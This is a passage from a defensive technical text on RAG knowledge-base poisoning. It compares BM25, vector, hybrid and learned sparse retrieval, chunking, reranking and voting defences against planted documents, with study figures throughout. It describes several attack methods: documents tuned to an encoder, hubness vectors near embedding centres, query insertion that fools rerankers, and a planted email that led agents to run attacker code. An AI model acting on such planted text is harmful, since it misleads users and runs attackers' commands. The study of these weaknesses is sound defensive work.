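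Some operators prune whole documents. *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning* (2024) cites work by Cormack and colleagues, who removed many spam pages from a large web collection using a simple classifier that judged each page by its content and metadata. Such a classifier can remove obvious junk before any search, but it probably wouldn't catch a well-written page with the wrong refund period.

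### Searching part of the collection first

A tiered index splits postings between a small first tier and one or more others. The software searches the first tier and goes to the next only if it has found too few results. In the textbook design, a document's tier for a word depends on how often the document uses that word, so a page that repeats "refund" gets into the first tier for "refund". An operator can assign tiers by quality instead.

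Suppose the retailer's first tier holds the four documents with quality scores of 0.7 or more, and the second holds the ticket and the planted page. A search for three documents never reaches the second tier. If the agent asks for five, the first tier has only four, so the software takes the best match from the second tier, which is the planted page. If it then sorts all five by score, the planted page comes first. The operator can prevent this by ranking first-tier documents above second-tier ones or by letting the search return fewer than five.

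Sorting results from several indexes together is also a problem because each index may calculate its own rarity values. Deshpande and Sundararaman found that two documents with identical word counts could get scores that differed by a factor of 1.6 only because they were in different parts of the collection. They corrected this by using one table of rarity values for the whole collection.

Their own design divides a billion documents into about 1,000 groups by topic and searches only the 40 that seem to best fit the query, so a document in any other group can't be returned, however relevant it is. In a test on 500,000 documents, searching 5% to 10% of the groups achieved 83% to 92% of a full search's score. The software chooses groups partly by how often the query's words occur in them, and partly by whether a single document contains several of the more distinctive words. One close match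 can therefore bring its whole group into the search, which again favours documents with a strong word match.

Many document stores don't need such compromises. Song and colleagues' test engine took 11 to 70 milliseconds to score every match in collections of 2.7 and 8.8 million passages on a single processor core. Venturini's exact index was up to 4.3 times slower than the leading approximate ones at finding the top 10 but was the fastest at finding the top 1,000. Exact search is much harder at web scale, where Deshpande and Sundararaman report 4 to 12 seconds per query for an ordinary index of a billion documents on disk. A company with a few million passages is probably safer scoring every match and including quality in the score than considering only the documents that survive a cut.

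### Titles, links and word positions

An index can also record where in a document each word occurs. A search system can use this to give extra weight to words in certain parts of the document, called fields, such as the title, which the author of a planted page normally writes.

Web search engines can index the words of a link, called anchor text, as if they were part of the page the link leads to. Anchor text is often an accurate short description, and it usually gives evidence from someone other than the page's author, though spammers can create links too. It can also produce odd results. Zobel and Moffat note that in late 2005, the top three Google results for "click here" were pages for Adobe Acrobat Reader, Macromedia Flash Player and Apple QuickTime, because hundreds of thousands of sites used those words to link to them.

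Word positions let the software give higher scores to documents in which the query's words occur close together. It can measure closeness by the length of the shortest stretch of text that contains them all. For the query "refund period", that stretch is two words long in "Refund period: customers may claim a refund within 30 days". It could be a thousand words long in a document that mentions refunds near the start and a trial period near the end. This scoring makes scattered keywords less effective, but a planted page that uses the exact phrase has the shortest possible stretch.

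### Words chosen by a neural network

Anchor text can put a page on the posting list for a word that the page does not contain. Learned sparse retrieval does this routinely. A neural network takes each document and outputs the words to index it under, with a weight for each. SPLADE is the best-known family of such models, and some versions also add words to the query.

In *An Alternative to FLOPS Regularization to Effectively Productionize SPLADE-Doc*, Porco, Mehra and colleagues (2025) describe a model from their work at Bloomberg that indexes a passage about estimating the burden of disease under "illness" and "load", though the passage uses neither word. A search for "illness" can therefore find the passage.

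The network can also add words that don't help identify the subject. When the researchers trained the model in the usual way, it gave the most weight for that passage to "what", which isn't in the text, followed by "is". "Disease" was well below both. Because the model added common words to so many documents, the average query matched 8.6 million of the 8.8 million passages, compared with just under a million for BM25. A search took 922 milliseconds in Solr, an open-source search engine, compared with 69 for BM25. When a query's posting lists include nearly every passage, the ranking depends almost entirely on the weights.

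Porco and colleagues changed the training to penalise words that appear in many documents. The average query then matched 1.9 million passages and took 161 milliseconds, with a small loss in ranking quality. They argue that exact skipping would not have solved the problem, because features such as filtering often require a working search engine to read whole lists.

Learned sparse retrieval could make a planted page more or less likely to appear in the results. A planted page that says only "refund" may also appear in the lists for "reimbursement" and "repayment", so it could match questions its author did not foresee. Rewording the question might then protect less than it does in a BM25 search, where the protection is already partial. But the genuine help page headed "money-back window" may now appear in the list for "refund" and compete with the planted one. The larger effect probably depends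 on how many genuine documents the store has on the subject, and an operator would have to test this on their own collection.

The added words are readable, unlike the numbers in an embedding. If a document turns up for an unexpected question, the operator can print the words and weights it is indexed under and see which words matched.

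## Choosing word matching, vectors or both

The operator of a document store can rank documents by matching words, comparing embeddings or combining the two. Most operators probably pick whichever method finds the most relevant documents, but the choice also affects which planted documents reach the model. Published studies seem to contradict each other about which method is safer.

### Two studies with opposite results

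Pereira and colleagues found that BM25 was more exposed to planted documents than a vector retriever or a graph-based one, which follows connections between related documents. They tested 432 versions of a RAG system, one for every combination of two question sets, the three retrievers, two language models and several other settings. Averaged over the other settings, a planted document appeared in the results 4 percentage points less often with the vector retriever than with BM25, and 17 points less often with the graph-based one. The system also gave the attacker's answer less often, by 7 points with the vector retriever and 14 with the graph-based one.

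Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, found almost no successful attacks on BM25. (At least two published defences share that name.) They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and made between 5% and 30% of the documents false. An attack succeeded if a planted document ranked above the genuine one and misled the model. Converted from rates into numbers of questions, the results were:

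| Share of documents planted | Questions counted | Successes with BM25 | Successes with vector retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 69 | 0 | 7 |
| 20% | 139 | 0 | 4 |
| 30% | 190 | 2 | 10 |

As rates, that is zero for BM25 at the first three levels, against 2.9% to 10.1% for vector retrieval.

### What the planted documents contained

Pereira and colleagues opened their planted documents with the question itself and repeated its main words, which is close to the best match BM25 can find. Kumar and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the genuine document for each question, changing the facts but keeping most of the keywords. BM25 should score the rewrite about the same as the original, because both contain the question's words about equally often, or slightly lower if the rewrite is longer. An embedding depends on the whole text, so the rewrite can be closer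 to the question than the original is.

So each study shows how the retrievers handle one kind of planted document, not which retriever is safer in general. A retriever that ranks a rewrite just below the genuine document also gives little protection. The rewrite can still reach the model, although Kumar and colleagues would not count it as a success.

Their BM25 retriever also worked badly. With 10% of the documents planted, it found the right document among its first five results for only 7% of the questions, compared with 26% for the vector retriever. A retriever that rarely finds the original will rarely find a rewrite containing the same words. Kumar and colleagues say the BM25 result shows the limits of the attack they studied and is not a defence. The vector results are also based on very few successes, which may be why they don't rise steadily with the share of planted documents.

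Repeating the question can also work against vectors. Sung and colleagues reached 100% exposure this way with the BGE-small encoder. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, HotpotQA questions had high exposure with every retriever. The average gap of 4 points between BM25 and vectors is small compared with the effects of passage count and language model. Returning five passages instead of two raised exposure by 9 points, and using one language model rather than the other raised attack success by 17. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection lowered attack success by about 4 points.

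The vector retriever's clearest advantage over BM25 was answer accuracy, which was 10 points higher. Better search finds more genuine evidence, which helps with or without an attack.

### Vector retrievers differ from one another

On 55 shopping queries, Yin and colleagues found that attacks tended to work slightly better with vector retrieval than with BM25. Almost all of the difference came from one of their seven attacks, which placed the altered product description about 2.2 ranks higher with vectors. The other six showed no significant difference.

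The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice between word matching and vectors. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) tested the same planted passages on three vector retrievers, which returned 85.9%, 81.1% and 42.6% of them. Against one published defence, the attack also succeeded less often with the third retriever (33.7% of the time) than with the first two (48.7% and 52.3%). An operator can't assume that a result for one encoder applies to another.

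Kumar and colleagues trained an encoder to rank false documents lower, using pairs of genuine and rewritten documents, and got mixed results. Successful attacks fell from seven to five at the 10% level but rose at the other three levels, from two to three, from four to nine and from ten to thirteen. The training did improve the search, which found the right document for 32% of questions at the 10% level, up from 26%.

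Their second defence did better. It answers the question once with all the passages and again with each one left out in turn, then drops the passage whose removal most changes the answer or the model's confidence. No attack succeeded in the tests they completed. But with five passages, it needs six model calls before the final answer. The researchers also expect it to miss planted documents when several support the same falsehood, because removing any one of them changes little.

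### Text tuned to an encoder

An attacker who knows which encoder a store uses can do more than repeat the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues studied this for planted instructions. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections and planted one document per question. The attacker couldn't see the collection or the inside of the encoder, but could use the encoder as any customer can.

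Text containing only the instruction never reached the top five, as we would expect, because an instruction to a model has little to do with a question about finance or medicine. After the researchers tuned the text to the encoder, the search returned it for nearly every question on most of the collections, and typically for more than 80% of questions on the two hardest, MS MARCO and ArguAna.

The size of the collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded, but competition from genuine documents did. A large collection therefore doesn't protect a question that few of its documents answer. Chang and colleagues measured competition by how similar the fifth-best genuine document was to the question, because a planted document has to beat that one to enter the top five. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed.

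Larger and newer encoders weren't safer. On a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of the eight encoders tested. Rewording the questions lowered retrieval by less than 10 points on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss.

Not knowing the encoder was a bigger obstacle. Text tuned to one encoder often failed on another from a different family, although text tuned to OpenAI's encoder worked on most of the others. *Semantic Chameleon*, by independent researcher Scott Thornton, found something similar with 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents tuned for other collections failed in all three attempts, while those tuned to the company's own encoder ranked first or second in all three. Three attempts are very few. Attackers can also often guess the encoder, because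 many companies use one of a handful of popular ones.

Chang and colleagues also tested what happens after retrieval, using a simulated email system with several cooperating agents. One planted email led the agents to run the attacker's code in up to 80% of trials. That test used GPT-4o, which is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The retrieval results don't depend on the language model, but they cover only vector search, since the researchers did not test hybrid retrieval or rerankers.

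### How hybrid retrieval combines scores

Hybrid retrieval should make such tuning harder, because a document that is close to the question only in the encoder's terms gets little help from word matching. One common method rescales the vector scores and word scores for each query to run from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average. Suppose three documents compete for the question about the refund period, with these invented scores:

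| Document | Vector score | Word score | Result with vectors only | Result with words at 30% | Result with words at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refund policy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Planted, tuned to the encoder | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Planted, repeats the question | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Adding word-matching scores to the vector scores moves the policy above the tuned document. It doesn't help against the document that repeats the question, which scores well on both and gains as the weight on word matching increases.

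Another method, reciprocal rank fusion, combines the results by rank instead of score. In the version Sung and colleagues tested, the software takes the first 100 results from each search and adds 1/(60 + rank) to a document's score for each list it appears on. A document that ranks first by vectors but is missing from the word-matching results gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A document that ranks 60th on both lists gets 2/120, or 0.0167, so it ranks higher.

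Like vector retrieval, hybrid retrieval needs competing documents. It works against a tuned document only if enough others appear on both lists. If the store has just three documents about refunds, the planted one may still get into the top ten even though it matches none of the question's words.

### Does hybrid retrieval raise the bar?

Thornton tested hybrid retrieval on 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. The attack used two documents that do harm only if the model receives both, so the main measure was how often both appeared in the top five results (co-retrieval). Documents tuned to the encoder did so in 19 of 50 trials with vector retrieval, but never with hybrid retrieval, whether word matching counted for 30%, 50% or 70% of the score.

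An ordinary attack uses one document, so how often either of the two appears matters more. With vector retrieval, that happened in 36 of the 50 trials. The paper doesn't give this figure for hybrid retrieval, so its result of 0 of 50 could include trials in which one of the documents still reached the model.

Thornton then tried documents aimed at both word matching and vectors, this time on a sample of 2,000 documents. Here "overall success" means that the search returned both documents for the target question and that they stayed out of most results for harmless questions:

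| Attack and retrieval | Documents in the collection | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at vectors, vector retrieval | 67,941 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Aimed at vectors, hybrid at any of the three weightings | 67,941 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Aimed at both, hybrid with words at 30% | 2,000 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Aimed at both, hybrid with words at 50% | 2,000 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
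| Aimed at both, hybrid with words at 70% | 2,000 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The stronger attack succeeded more often against hybrid retrieval than against vector retrieval. Co-retrieval rose from 38% to 100%, and overall success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. The paper concludes that hybrid retrieval makes even this attack significantly harder, but it compares the 38% co-retrieval rate for vectors with the 20% to 44% overall success rate for the hybrid.

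This doesn't prove that hybrid retrieval made things worse. The attack was stronger, and the collection was only about 3% as large, so planted documents probably had far fewer genuine ones to outrank. The paper reports no test of the stronger attack against plain vector retrieval on the same 2,000 documents, which would be needed to isolate the retriever's effect.

Thornton also recommends giving word matching at least half the weight, but the results don't support that very well. Against the weaker attack, a weight of 30% did as well as 50% or 70%. Against the stronger one, the attack's overall success was lowest at 30%. With 25 trials at each setting, some of the difference between 5 and 11 successes could be chance, but the table shows no advantage for the heavier weights.

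The planted pair reached the top five in every trial at all three weights, so the difference in overall success comes entirely from the harmless questions. Heavier word weighting apparently kept the planted documents out of more unrelated results. That makes them harder for a monitor to notice but doesn't change what the model receives for the target question. The co-retrieval column is the relevant one for an operator who mainly wants to prevent wrong answers, and it shows no benefit from any of the weightings.

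In a further test on Wikipedia articles, co-retrieval was 100% in all 25 trials, even though the planted documents were aimed only at vectors. Thornton still reports 0% overall success with both vector and hybrid retrieval, because the documents also appeared for nearly every harmless question, which counts as failure under the paper's definition. They may have appeared so often because the sample of 2,000 general articles contained little about computer security, so nothing competed with them on either the word-matching or the vector part of the hybrid score.

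The first experiment is good evidence that hybrid retrieval can stop a pair of documents tuned only to vectors when the collection has plenty of material on the subject. It doesn't show that hybrid retrieval stops an attacker who also plans for word matching. That attack takes more work, since just adding keywords to the vector-tuned documents failed in all 25 configurations Thornton tried. The paper doesn't measure how the weighting affects ordinary search quality, which an operator would need to know before choosing a weight.

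Retrieving a planted pair doesn't guarantee harm. Thornton gave both documents directly to five models in 15 scenarios and checked whether the replies contained usable attack instructions. GPT-5.3 produced such instructions in 7 scenarios, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 8 each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and Llama 4 in 14. Another model, acting as judge, found a safety violation in 1 of Claude's replies and 5 of GPT-5.3's, so the order of the models depends on the measure. When a model received only the harmless-looking document of the pair, the attack never worked.

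### Why the centre is a weak point

Vector retrieval has another weakness that ordinary word matching doesn't share, because a point near the centre of a collection's embeddings can be close to many unrelated questions.

In the store with three one-line documents about refunds, warranties and delivery, an encoder might represent the documents as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two of them are 1.41 apart, but their centre, (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), is 0.82 from each. A vague question that the encoder places at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.87 from every document but 0.29 from the centre, so a planted entry at the centre would rank first. A question clearly about refunds, at (0.9, 0.1, 0), is 0.14 from the refund document, so that document would still rank first.

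Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes the problem worse. In any collection, the average squared distance between two documents is about twice the average squared distance from a document to the centre. With only two or three numbers, distances vary so much that most documents have a close neighbour anyway, but with hundreds, distances tend to bunch around their average. The centre can then be closer to a document than its nearest neighbour is, even though hardly any genuine documents lie there.

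Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, call an attack on this gap the Black-Hole Attack. They added planted vectors equal to about 1% of the collection. Placing them all near the overall centre filled about 30% of the top-ten places. Real collections cover many subjects, so placing them near the centres of groups of similar documents worked much better. The paper says that this filled roughly 80% of the places, but its detailed results show that 80% is the best case:

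| Collection | Top-ten places filled by planted entries | Questions with at least one planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65% to 81% | 87% to 95% |
| Natural Questions | 46% to 59% | 69% to 81% |
| MS MARCO | 30% to 58% | 46% to 75% |

The ranges cover three encoders and four ways of searching the vectors, from exact search to fast approximate methods. Changing the search method made little difference, because the weakness comes from the positions of the vectors. The attack was less effective when genuine documents closely matched the question, as the refund example suggests.

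In one test, a question-answering system's score on HotpotQA fell from 51.8 to 37.0 out of 100. Unlike in *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker didn't need to know what users would ask.

Two conditions limit the risk. One per cent of HotpotQA's 5.2 million documents is about 52,000 entries, and an operator who monitors the size of the index should notice that many. More importantly, the attacker has to insert vectors, not just text. If the operator's own encoder computes every embedding from the text, someone who can only edit a wiki page can't choose the page's vector.

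The risk is greater for a company that downloads a collection with the embeddings already computed. Li and colleagues tested three public collections of this kind, and planted entries filled 71% to 76% of the top-ten places. Recomputing all the embeddings removes the planted vectors. The researchers consider this too expensive to do often, but an operator could do it once when importing a collection.

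### Finding entries that match too many questions

An entry that appears for many unrelated questions should be detectable by counting. Li and colleagues ran a set of test searches, counted how often each stored entry appeared, and removed those that appeared unusually often. When the attacker had used the collection itself to place the vectors, this cut the attacker's vectors' share of top-ten places on HotpotQA from 77% to 7%. The search still returned about 96% of the correct results.

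It did much worse when the attacker had used public questions from elsewhere. The planted share fell only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions. The researchers had used stored documents as their test searches, but these planted vectors were closer to questions than to documents. Searching with real users' questions might catch more of them, though the paper doesn't test this.

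*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports better results for a similar approach, which found 90% of the planted entries while flagging only 0.2% of the collection for review. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a detection rate depends on how closely the test searches resemble the questions the attacker had in mind. Some genuine entries, such as a general help page, also match many questions, so a person should review flagged entries before deleting them.

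Three methods adjusted the vectors so that no point would be close to everything. The best one cut the planted share to between 2% and 12%, but the search then returned only 59% to 77% of the correct results. The second kept more of the correct results but hardly reduced the attack, and the third made the search almost useless.

### Why an inverted index has no such centre

In a BM25 search, a document that shares no term with the query scores zero, even if its vector is close to the query's. To match many unrelated questions, a document must contain their words, which makes it longer and lowers its score. A word that occurs once has a frequency weight of 1.00 in a document of average length, 0.21 in one ten times as long and 0.05 in one fifty times as long. Common question words such as "what" and "how" would add little to the score.

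This protects against a single document that matches every question, but not against one written for a particular question. Learned sparse retrieval can lose some of this protection if it adds common words to many documents.

Hybrid retrieval might limit the damage from planted vectors, since an entry with no matching words would gain nothing from word matching. Li and colleagues did not test this. The protection would again depend on having enough genuine documents that score well on both word matching and vector similarity.

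### Making the choice

A company can use different search methods for different documents. The kitchen-appliance company can search its restricted policy index with whichever method finds the right policy most often. For its technical notes, it needs to make some use of vectors to match customers' wording. The ranking method matters most for the manufacturers' pages, because most changes to them enter the index without anyone reading them.

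For each index, the company can collect a few hundred real questions, mark the documents that answer them, and compare how well BM25, vectors and two or three hybrid weightings find those documents. It can then add harmless test documents to a separate copy of the index and count how often each method returns them. Both measurements are needed because a retriever that finds almost nothing also returns few test documents.

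| Conditions | Likely weakness | What to measure before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions use the same words as the documents, and the store uses BM25 | Short documents that repeat the question | Target exposure for documents containing all or part of a question, and how often BM25 finds the right document |
| Questions and documents use different words, and the store uses vectors | Documents tuned to the encoder, especially a popular one | How similar the fifth-best genuine document is to each question, and exposure with each encoder under consideration |
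| The store uses hybrid retrieval and has many documents on each subject | Documents that match both the words and the meaning of a question | Search quality and exposure at several weightings, using the same questions and the full collection |
| The store uses hybrid retrieval and has few documents on some subjects | Documents that do well on only one side but face little competition | The number of questions with fewer than k genuine documents on both lists |
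| A supplier provides the embeddings, or outsiders can write vectors to the index | Entries near the centre that match many unrelated questions | Whether recomputed embeddings match the supplied ones, and which entries appear for unusually many real questions |
| Many people can edit or copy genuine documents | Near-copies with a changed fact, which can rank beside the original under any method | How often an altered copy reaches the top-k, including when it ranks below the original |

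## Chunk size, reranking and combining passages

An operator also chooses how long the chunks are, whether a reranker reorders them after the first search, how many go to the model, and whether the model reads them together or one at a time. Any of these choices can keep a planted document that ranked well in that search from influencing the answer, but most can also lose the correct document.

### How chunking splits a match

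Most systems index chunks instead of whole documents because a chunk fits easily in the model's input and its embedding covers only one subject. A single chunk of a planted document then has to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Suppose a planted page opens with the customer's question and gives the false 90-day refund period three paragraphs later. The opening chunk matches the question but doesn't contain the false figure, and the chunk that does may match too weakly to reach the top-k.

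Genuine documents break up in the same way. In the earlier BM25 example, a short notice about refurbished goods narrowly outranked the full returns policy, which is four times as long, for the query "refurbished refund period". If the software cuts the policy into four chunks as long as the notice, the policy no longer loses points for length, and the result depends on where the cuts fall. With the same rarity values as before, the scores are:

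| Chunk | Score |
|---|---|
| The notice, with each of the three words once | 13.7 |
| Policy chunk with "refurbished" twice, "refund" twice and "period" once | 18.0 |
| Policy chunk with "refurbished" twice and "period" once, if every "refund" falls in another chunk | 11.7 |

Operators often let neighbouring chunks overlap or repeat the document's title in every chunk, so that splitting the document loses less context. These measures also help planted documents. A repeated title, for example, puts words chosen by the document's author into every chunk.

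Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to a question remains after chunking. They divided the vector similarity between the question and the document's best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document, so a ratio of 1 means chunking made no difference. For texts from three earlier attacks, cut into chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.30 to 0.34. Every text scored below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk.

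But a 128-character chunk holds only about 20 words, much less than most systems use. At 512 characters, the medians for the same attacks were close to 0.70. Small chunks alone also don't block attacks. Texts designed for chunking kept a median of 0.81 at 128 characters, and only 7% fell below 0.70.

The researchers then compared attack success in a simple system, which searched whole documents, with success in one that used chunking and a reranker. The ranges cover three question sets and six language models:

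| Planted texts | Simple system | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84% to 93% | 12% to 17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85% to 94% | 14% to 24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88% to 96% | 27% to 37% |
| Designed for chunking and reranking | 90% to 96% | 89% to 96% |

This comparison changes two things at once, but it probably used 512-character chunks, because the new texts' success rates match those the researchers measured elsewhere with that size. The older texts kept about 0.7 of their match at that size, so the reranker probably caused much of the drop. *Confundo* (2026) also reports that realistic document processing can considerably weaken earlier attacks, which assume that the software indexes their text unchanged.

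Software usually splits a document into chunks and then embeds each chunk separately. Late chunking runs the whole document through the encoder first and then divides the result, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it. With 128-character chunks, late chunking lowered the success rate of the new texts from 80–86% to 70–77%, but it made little difference with 512-character chunks.

### What a reranker adds

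In vector retrieval, the encoder processes the question and each passage separately, so the software can compute the passages' embeddings in advance. A typical reranker is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one passage together. It can compare each word of the question with each word of the passage, and it outputs a single relevance score. The reranker can't run until the question arrives, so the software reranks only the top results, often 50 or 100.

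A passage whose embedding is close to the question's may therefore still score poorly with the reranker if it doesn't seem to answer the question. But the reranker's score, like the scores from the first search, doesn't measure accuracy.

In tests reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a small reranker lowered the rate at which planted documents reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and two larger ones lowered it to about 68%. Combining hybrid retrieval with reranking gave a rate of 67.3%. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds per question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) reports that reranking strongly weakens previous attacks, but that a new attack can succeed against it with a single planted document.

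A reranker can rank an irrelevant passage highly if the passage contains the search query. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted queries into passages on unrelated subjects and had four rerankers score them against the top 100 BM25 results. The irrelevant passage reached the top five in 9% to 37% of cases, depending on the reranker, when the query was inserted once, and in 43% to 61% when it was inserted three times. A version of one reranker more than three times as large was hardly more resistant.

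Some operators use a general language model to judge relevance, to rerank results or to label documents for testing. The evidence is mixed on whether query words mislead these models. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* and found that query words in random or irrelevant passages strongly influenced the models' judgments. Tamber and Lin found almost no such effect in the two models they tested. GPT-4o never gave a passage one of the top two scores just because it contained the full query, and a small Llama model did so in at most 3% of cases.

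More recent results suggest that the weakness persists in some models. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted query phrases into passages from a standard search test. GPT-OSS-20B then overrated passages 27% of the time, up from 22%, and Qwen3-32B did so 38% of the time, up from 26%. A filter designed to remove injected text lowered the rates to 21% and 29%, but it worked less well against irrelevant text that resembled an ordinary passage, and it sometimes deleted legitimate content.

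Differences in the passages tested may explain part of the disagreement. Tamber and Lin used passages that were on random subjects or made of scrambled words, whereas many passages in a search test are already close to the query. A judge might ignore query words in nonsense but give them too much weight in a passage that nearly answers the question.

Both of Tamber and Lin's judges were much worse at detecting an unrelated sentence in an otherwise relevant passage. GPT-4o gave 53% of such passages a perfect score and 98% one of the top two scores. High scores are partly reasonable, because the passages still answer the query, but they mean that an instruction hidden in a good help page may barely affect the page's score.

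A reranker can also look for signs that a document was planted. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues compare the retrieved documents with each other, because planted documents often resemble the question but not the genuine documents. This seems less likely to catch a copy of the refund policy with one number changed, which resembles both the question and the genuine documents. In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) propose a reranking defence that uses the existing vector retriever and needs no training.

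### How many passages to give the model

A planted passage is more likely to reach the model when the model reads more passages. One ranked seventh is left out if the model gets five passages but included if it gets ten. Reading more passages can also reduce the share that is planted. If planted passages hold only the top five ranks, they make up everything the model reads when it gets five passages, but a quarter when it gets 20.

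The evidence on retrieving more passages is mixed. Pereira and colleagues found higher exposure with five passages than with two, while Zou and colleagues found that using 50 passages instead of five greatly reduced attack success on HotpotQA. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that success stayed about the same as the number of passages rose from 5 to 30.

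Additional passages help only if they contain the right answer. If the store has only three genuine documents about refunds, any further genuine results will be about something else and won't contradict the planted one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that most attacks weakened when the collection contained more texts with the correct answer. To check whether retrieving more passages would help, an operator can take a sample of important questions and count how many of the first 5, 10 and 20 results for each contain the right answer.

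### Testing whether a match depends on a few words

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two defences that work before the model receives any text. Both target documents that match a question only because someone has added text to them. They test whether the match depends on a small part of the document, whereas the overlap filters described earlier look for the question's words.

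RAGPart works in four steps:

1. The software cuts each document into five fragments and computes an embedding for each.
2. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of three fragments. There are ten such groups, so each document gets ten averaged embeddings.
3. It searches ten times, using a different one of those embeddings for each document every time.
4. It keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

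Suppose the added text is in two of the five fragments. Three of the ten groups then contain both altered fragments, six contain one, and one contains neither. If averaging makes a single altered fragment harmless, as the researchers assume, the document ranks well in only three lists and loses to documents that rank well in all ten. With three altered fragments, seven of the ten groups contain at least two, and the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, voting gives a strict guarantee only if the search returns a single document, which would make the search much less useful.

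RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. It hides a few words of each document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding some words lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes them. It then reranks the shortened documents and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

Without a defence, planted documents appeared in the results for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the attack and the encoder. RAGPart cut this to at most 14%, and RAGMask to at most 9%. The paper calls this rate attack success, but it only measures whether planted documents were retrieved, since no model wrote answers.

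The paper also describes the loss in ordinary search quality as small, but its detailed results don't really support that. The share of questions for which the search found at least one correct document fell by 16 to 37 percentage points with RAGPart and by 9 to 20 points with RAGMask. The RAGMask losses come from a different setting than its exposure figures. A further test on financial questions, hiding ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, shows the trade-off more clearly:

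| Drop in similarity that RAGMask allows | Questions with a correct document, nothing planted | Questions with a planted document, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 74% | 49% |

RAGMask is also slow. Checking 20 candidates of 200 tokens each, ten tokens at a time, takes 400 runs of the encoder for every question. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance but has to search ten sets of embeddings.

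Neither defence can stop a false document that matches the question naturally. A page that wrongly gives the refund period as 90 days is about refund periods throughout, so it has no suspicious part to remove. The researchers argue that defences at this stage can't solve the problem.

### Ten passages and a vote

Other defences limit how much planted passages can influence the answer once they reach the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately, then combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

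The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the refund agent retrieves ten passages and answers from each one separately. One genuine document gives an outdated period of 14 days, and some don't answer the question:

| Passages planted | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 14 days | Votes for 90 days | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 days |
| Six | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 90 days |

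With two planted passages and eight genuine ones, the correct answer leads by four votes among the genuine passages. The attacker controls only two votes, so no wording of the planted passages can change the result. Xiang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted passages. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, but it assumes a limit on how many passages the attacker can plant.

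With six planted passages, only four genuine ones remain, so 30 days would lose the vote six to four even if all four gave that answer. Xiang and colleagues consider the problem unsolvable from the passages alone once planted passages outnumber useful genuine ones, because a person reading them couldn't identify the right answer either.

Free-form answers are harder to count because "30 days" and "within a month" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers, then prompts the model to answer again using only the remaining keywords, without the passages. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers, "90" is discarded when there are two planted passages. With six planted passages, both "30" and "90" are kept, and the model has to choose between them. Another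 version combines the model's predictions word by word, which works better for longer answers.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when no passages were planted, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack. Most of their tests assumed that one passage in ten was planted. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

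RobustRAG did worse on clean collections in later tests by Shen, Imana and colleagues (*ReliabilityRAG*, 2025). Across three language models, its accuracy on short answers ranged from 1 point above an ordinary system's to 10 points below. When the models wrote biographies, it scored 14 to 20 points lower on a 100-point scale, because a few keywords leave out most of what a biography needs.

Isolating the passages has other drawbacks. Ten passages require ten model calls plus a final one. A question also becomes harder to answer if its answer is split between two documents. Putting the passages in larger groups reduces both problems but weakens the protection. If two of the ten passages are planted, they can affect at most two of the five groups when each group holds two passages, but they can affect both groups when each holds five.

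### Looking for passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers to choose passages, which it then gives to the model in full:

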